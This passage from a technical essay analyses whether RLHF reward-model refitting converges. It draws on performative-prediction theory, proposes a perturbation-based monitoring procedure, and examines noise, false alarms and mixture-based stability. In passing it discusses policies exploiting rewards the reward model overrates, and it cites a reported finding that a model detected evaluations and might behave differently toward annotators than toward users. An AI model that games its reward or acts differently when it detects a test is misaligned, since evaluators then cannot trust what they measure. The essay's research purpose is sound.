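No published RLHF run seems to have measured, in each round, how far the next reward model would move if the current one changed slightly, though one may have done so under another name. The closest is a four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, who discuss the convergence theorem in an appendix. They don't expect the theorem to cover their setup, because a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy, and they conclude that the distribution map is "generally not ε-sensitive". They did not measure ε or the Jacobian.

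That conclusion is slightly too strong for the ideal policy, whose probabilities change smoothly with the reward whenever τ is positive. But at their τ of 0.0001, the slope in the earlier two-response example can reach 2,500 per unit of reward gap, so ε, though finite, would be far too large to guarantee anything.

Gao and colleagues estimated a Jacobian with a language model in the loop, but they did so for a router with five parameters and used no human judges.

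### A monitoring procedure

A developer could adapt the perturbed deployments of Gao and colleagues to RLHF. Comparing reward models by their parameters would not work well, because two refits to the same data can have different parameters and give nearly the same rewards. The developer would instead choose a few features of a response, such as its length, its agreement with the user and its confidence, and measure how much reward a model gives for each. The features need a common unit, for instance reward per standard deviation of the feature. Each round would then go as follows:

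1. For each feature, make two copies of the current reward model. One adds a small bonus η per unit of the feature, and the other subtracts it.
2. Train a policy on each copy, always from the same starting model. Also train two policies on the unchanged reward model, with different random seeds.
3. Collect fresh judgments on all the policies' responses over the same period, assigning annotators at random.
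4. Refit a reward model to each policy's judgments and measure its reward for every feature.
5. For each feature, take the difference between the two refits and divide by 2η. This gives one column of a response matrix.
6. Compute the matrix's largest singular value, with an interval that reflects both the noise in the judgments and the difference between the two unchanged runs. Compare it with 1.

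With three features, this takes eight training runs per round. The result covers only those features, so a value below 1 doesn't rule out strong feedback through an untested one. A value clearly above 1 still shows that some small change would grow in the next refit.

For the result to work as a warning, five things have to be true:

- The convergence theory applies to neural reward models, at least locally.
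- The developer can afford an estimate that is precise enough.
- The response near the current reward model is similar to the response wherever refitting goes next.
- People and policies respond to a short test as they would to a real update.
- A value above 1 means trouble.

### Reward models are not convex

The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, and the loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters. The best reply comes from Mofakhami and colleagues, who need the loss to be strongly convex only in the predictions. Their condition for convergence is

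√(CK) × M/γ < 1.

K is an upper bound on the χ² divergence between two data distributions divided by the squared difference in predictions. M is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to a prediction, and γ is now the curvature of the loss with respect to the prediction. C is at least 1 and accounts for changes in how common each input is.

For a preference model, the prediction is the reward gap between two responses. M is at most 1, and the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that people prefer the first response. The curvature is 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. In the two-response example with τ = 0.1, K is at least 100. The left side of the condition is at least 50 if gaps never exceed 1, and about 1,500 if they can reach 5, so the theorem gives no guarantee here.

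Another obstacle is that the χ² divergence is infinite if one policy produces responses that another never does. This can happen with top-p sampling, which Wolf and colleagues used to generate responses, because it excludes the least likely tokens. Networks of a fixed size also do not form a convex class of functions, and without convexity the theorem guarantees only that refitting gets close to a stable model.

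A local version of the theory is more promising. Near a stable reward model, it is enough that the average loss curves upwards in every direction and that the Jacobian's spectral radius is below 1. However, large networks have many directions in which the loss is almost flat, and these make the inverse of H, the matrix of second derivatives, large in the Jacobian formula. If the curvature in one such direction is 0.001, a change of 0.01 in the average gradient along it moves the refitted parameters by 10. A monitor based on parameters would then raise an alarm even if the rewards had barely changed.

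Measuring the rewards for chosen features avoids most of these alarms. But a direction may look flat only because the current policy never produces the responses that would test it, and the next policy may produce them. The developer should therefore also measure rewards on responses from older policies.

### Few runs and noisy judgments

Strong feedback would take relatively few judgments to detect. In the earlier example with three answer lengths, the refitted bonus per paragraph responds to the current one at a rate of −1/(3τ). Suppose each judgment measures how much better one answer is than another, with a random error whose standard deviation is 2 units, and the developer collects judgments in two branches, one with the bonus set to 0.1 and one with it set to −0.1. If the true rate is −2, about 800 judgments per branch give a standard error of 0.5, so the rate is two standard errors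 below −1. If the true rate is −0.9, showing that it is above −1 requires a standard error of 0.05 and nearly 70,000 judgments per branch. For comparison, Wolf and colleagues collected preferences on 1,000 instructions per round.

Differences between training runs add noise that collecting more judgments cannot remove. If chance differences in training typically move the refitted bonus by 0.05, estimating the rate with a standard error of 0.05 would take at least 50 pairs of runs. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, four rounds took about 35 hours on one A100 GPU, or roughly nine hours each. The 100 runs would therefore take about five weeks on that GPU, for a single feature and a policy with only 410 million parameters.

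The small number of refits is less of a problem. The bank needed 36 rounds to learn much from its sequence of past models, but here each round provides its own estimate. Gao and colleagues' theory suits this case because their intervals become accurate as the data per round grow, even if the number of rounds stays fixed.

Testing every round does create false alarms, however. Suppose the true response is exactly 1, and the developer raises an alarm whenever a test at the 5 percent level puts it above 1. Over 20 rounds, the chance of at least one false alarm is

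1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent

if the tests are independent. False alarms are rarer when the true response is well below 1. With a response of 0.8 and a standard error of 0.2, the chance over 20 rounds is about 8 percent.

Testing each round at the 0.25 percent level keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5 percent, even if the tests are not independent. It also makes each test less sensitive, so the developer would need about 2.2 times as much data to keep an 80 percent chance of detecting a given excess in any one round.

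Taking the largest response over several features also biases the result upwards. If each entry of a three-by-three matrix has a standard error of 0.2 and there is no feedback, the largest singular value still averages about 0.5. The developer can avoid this bias by using half of the judgments to find the direction with the largest response and the other half to measure the response in that direction.

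### An exploit that nobody has found yet

Even a perfect local estimate can fail to predict the next round. In the two-response example, the estimate missed a steep response because the policy was saturated. A newly discovered exploit causes a similar problem because the policy hardly uses it at first.

Suppose the reward model overrates a strange kind of response that the reference model writes once in a billion responses, and gives all other responses equal rewards. The table shows how often the ideal policy would write the strange kind.

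| Extra reward for the exploit | Share of responses at τ = 0.1 | Share of responses at τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.002% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 99.99% |
| 2.0 | 33% | over 99.99% |
| 2.5 | 98.6% | over 99.99% |

At an extra reward of 1.0 and τ = 0.1, a batch of 1,000 responses would almost certainly contain no example of the exploit, even if the reward rose by 0.1. At an extra reward of 1.5, extrapolating from the local slope predicts that raising it to 2.0 would increase the share of responses using the exploit to about 2 percent, but the actual share would be 33 percent.

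The last column suggests a remedy. Besides the small perturbations, the developer could train one policy with half the usual KL coefficient. At an extra reward of 1.0, this policy would use the exploit in a third of its responses, well before the ordinary policy used it noticeably.

Real training is less predictable than the ideal policy. It can only reinforce responses that the policy happens to generate, so the exploit may stay unused for a long time and then spread quickly once it appears. The exploit might not appear in the extra run either, so while such a run can reveal some jumps early, seeing none is weak evidence that there are none.

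### A short test and a slow response

A test that lasts a week misses whatever takes people longer than a week. Suppose the policy's responses feed back into the next reward model at a rate of 0.5 within the same round. Users' prompts eventually add another 0.6, but users cover only a fifth of the remaining distance each round. If θ is the reward model's distance from its stable value and u is the prompts' contribution, then

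uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + 0.2(0.6θₜ − uₜ)

θₜ₊₁ = 0.5θₜ + uₜ₊₁.

The full response is 1.1, and the loop diverges. Its long-run growth factor is the larger solution of λ² − 1.42λ + 0.4 = 0, or about 1.03 per round, so the error doubles roughly every 22 rounds. A one-round test gives 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.62, which looks safe, and the monitor could show that same value every time.

To detect this slow response, the developer could leave some users on an old policy for months and keep comparing their prompts with everyone else's. That would give a better estimate, but the developer may have refitted the reward model several times by then.

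The policy may also behave differently during a test. In "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card" (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that its language model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. A policy that recognized annotators' prompts could respond differently to annotators than to users.

How much this matters depends on where the real training data come from. If the real refits use the same annotators and kinds of prompts as the test, the policy's behavior affects both in the same way, so the estimated response is still correct for the refits. The estimate could be badly wrong if the test uses artificial prompts and the real refits use conversations with the public. In that case, the developer should run the perturbed policies on randomly chosen real conversations, with safeguards for the people involved.

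### What a value above 1 means

A largest singular value above 1 does not mean that refitting will diverge, because the spectral radius may still be below 1. The outcome also depends on which data the developer keeps. Suppose there is one feature, the refit responds to it at a rate g near the stable point, and each refit uses equal amounts of data from every round so far. The error then changes by

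errorₜ₊₁ = errorₜ × (1 + (g − 1)/t).

If the developer keeps all the data, the error after many rounds behaves like t^(g−1), where t is the number of rounds and g is the response rate, so it shrinks whenever g is below 1. With three answer lengths and τ = 0.1, g was −3.3, which made refits to only the newest data cycle but did no lasting harm when all the data were kept. Even when g is 1.2, the error grows only like t^0.2, so it doubles only after 32 times as many rounds. With several features, the error shrinks if every eigenvalue of the response matrix has a real part below 1. A developer who keeps all the data should therefore track the eigenvalues and their signs, because monitoring the norm would cause many false alarms.

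Refitting can also converge in other cases where the simple theorem does not apply. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that refitting converges on a broader class of problems when it reuses data from earlier models than when it uses only the latest data, and that it can do so faster than the best possible rate for ordinary refitting. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) studies data that depend on past models as well as the current one. As Farina and Perdomo summarize it, retraining converges to the stable signals in the data if the distribution splits in a particular way into a part that responds to the model and a part that does not.

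Even if the value is below 1, the loop may settle on a bad reward model. In the example with three answer lengths, the stable bonus is zero, so the policy writes all three lengths equally often. Annotators prefer two paragraphs, so two thirds of the answers have the wrong length. This is better than the cycle, in which almost all of them do, but the reward model has learned nothing useful. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites worst-case examples in which stable solutions have the highest possible loss after deployment.

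A developer who responds to an alarm by forcing the number down can also make the model worse. The bank's forecast diverges when ε = 1.2, but adding a penalty of ¼θ² to the training loss lowers the contraction factor to 0.8, and the forecast settles at 3.33. But deploying this forecast leads to an average loss of 5, so the bank would underestimate its losses by a third in every round. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* warns that a penalty strong enough to bring ρ below 1 may eliminate the stable points worth finding.

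### Stability without knowing the sensitivity

In September 2026, Farina and Perdomo showed that an institution can reach a form of stability without knowing ε, and even if ε is infinite. Their method replaces the single stable model with a mixture, meaning a list of models from which the institution draws at random. A mixture μ is stable to within an error a if

E[ℓ(z; θ)] ≤ minimum over θ′ of E[ℓ(z; θ′)] + a.

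In both averages, θ is a random draw from μ and z comes from D(θ). The left side averages each model's score on the data it produced, while the right side averages one fixed model's score on all those data. In a stable mixture, no single fixed model would have done noticeably better on the data that the mixture produced.

In the example with a jump at ½, no single forecast is stable. Drawing 0 or 1 with equal probability isn't stable either, because each forecast is always wrong about its own outcome, and a constant forecast of ½ would have a much lower loss on the pooled outcomes. But an equal mixture of ½ and a forecast just below ½ is almost stable, because it produces equal numbers of zeros and ones, for which ½ is the best single forecast.

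The proof that such mixtures exist treats the problem as a game. The institution picks a mixture, and a critic picks a rival model that would have had a lower loss on the mixture's data. If the critic chose first, the institution could deploy the rival, and the difference in loss would be zero. When the loss is convex, the minimax theorem implies that the order of play does not change the value of the game. The institution can therefore move first and still keep the critic's advantage as small as it likes.

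To find the mixture, Farina and Perdomo use a cutting-plane method:

1. Choose a model near the middle of the region of parameters still under consideration.
2. Deploy it, collect a batch of data and calculate the average loss gradient, treating the data as fixed.
3. Discard the part of the region on the side towards which the loss rises.
4. Repeat until the remaining region is very small.
5. Calculate how often to use each deployed model, which requires no further deployments.

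For d parameters and an error of a, this takes about d log(1/a) deployments, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. It works for any distribution map if the loss is convex with bounded gradients. The total data needed grows like d/a², or like d/a if the loss is strongly convex.

The number of deployments is close to the best possible when a is small compared with 1/d. To prove this, Farina and Perdomo construct problems in which each deployment reveals only the value and slope of a hidden convex function at one point. In these problems, any method that finds a stable mixture also finds the function's minimum, and earlier work had shown how many such measurements any method needs to find it.

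Finding a single stable model can be far harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that when ρ is only slightly above 1, any method may need a number of refits that grows exponentially with d. The problem is still PPAD-hard with squared error and a straight-line response if each parameter must stay within a fixed range.

Farina and Perdomo prove that when ρ is at most 1, the average of the models in their mixture is itself a stable model, so the institution doesn't need to keep randomizing. Unlike the number of rounds in ordinary refitting, the number of deployments does not grow as ρ approaches 1.

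### What mixtures leave unsolved in RLHF

The guarantee requires a convex loss, so it does not cover a full neural reward model. Farina and Perdomo give an example in which no mixture is close to stable. The forecast is a number θ between 0 and 1, and deploying it makes the outcome equal to θ. The loss is 1 − (outcome − forecast)², which is lowest when the forecast is far from the outcome. Every mixture has a loss of 1 on the data it produces, and at least one of the fixed forecasts 0 and 1 would have reduced the loss on those data by at least ¼.

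A developer could restore convexity by training only the reward model's last layer, since the usual preference loss is convex in those weights. But a last layer with 2,000 weights would still need thousands of deployments, each of which requires training a policy and collecting judgments. The method looks more practical for a few adjustable bonuses on top of a fixed reward model. With three bonuses (d = 3) and an error of a = 0.01, d log(1/a) is about 14, ignoring constant factors.

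For larger models, the earlier method of Farina and Perdomo may be more useful. The developer refits to all the data so far in every round and finally draws at random from all the models deployed along the way. In the example with a jump, starting from 0, the forecasts are 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on, and they approach ½. If the loss is strongly convex, the expected error after T rounds is at most

M²(1 + ln T) / (2γT),

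where M now bounds the loss gradient in the parameters and γ is again the curvature in the parameters. The number of parameters does not appear. With M = γ = 1, the bound is 0.10 after 20 rounds. With a more realistic γ of 0.01 it is 10, which is useless for a preference loss that starts at about 0.7. Still, the method resembles what worked best for Wolf and colleagues, which was also to keep all the data.

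Deploying a mixture would also be awkward. The developer would have to maintain several policies and assign them at random, so the same question could get quite different answers on different days. The theory assumes that each policy's data depend only on that policy, but someone who talks to several policies will form habits based on all of them.

The earlier paper has a version of the guarantee for this case, in which the data may depend on every past model in any way, so it also covers users who adapt slowly. This version is weaker. It guarantees that, over many rounds, no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that arrived, but the models may keep changing.

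None of these results guarantees that the reward model is good. A mixture can be stable while annotators reward confident mistakes. Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once it becomes a target, may also apply. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish it from performative prediction.

These results suggest a measure that is easier to monitor than the Jacobian because it needs no perturbed runs. After each round, the developer can record how well the current reward model predicts the new judgments, then compare the average with that of the best single reward model in hindsight. The reward models that Nie and colleagues trained in September, October and November 2024 correctly predicted an average of 58 percent of annotators' choices in the following month's batch. The December reward model predicted 74 percent on the same batches. It had trained on data from those batches,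 which may explain part of the difference, and accuracy is not the loss that the theory uses. But a gap of 16 percentage points suggests that the sequence was far from stable, whether the cause was feedback, the new image feature or a change in the users.
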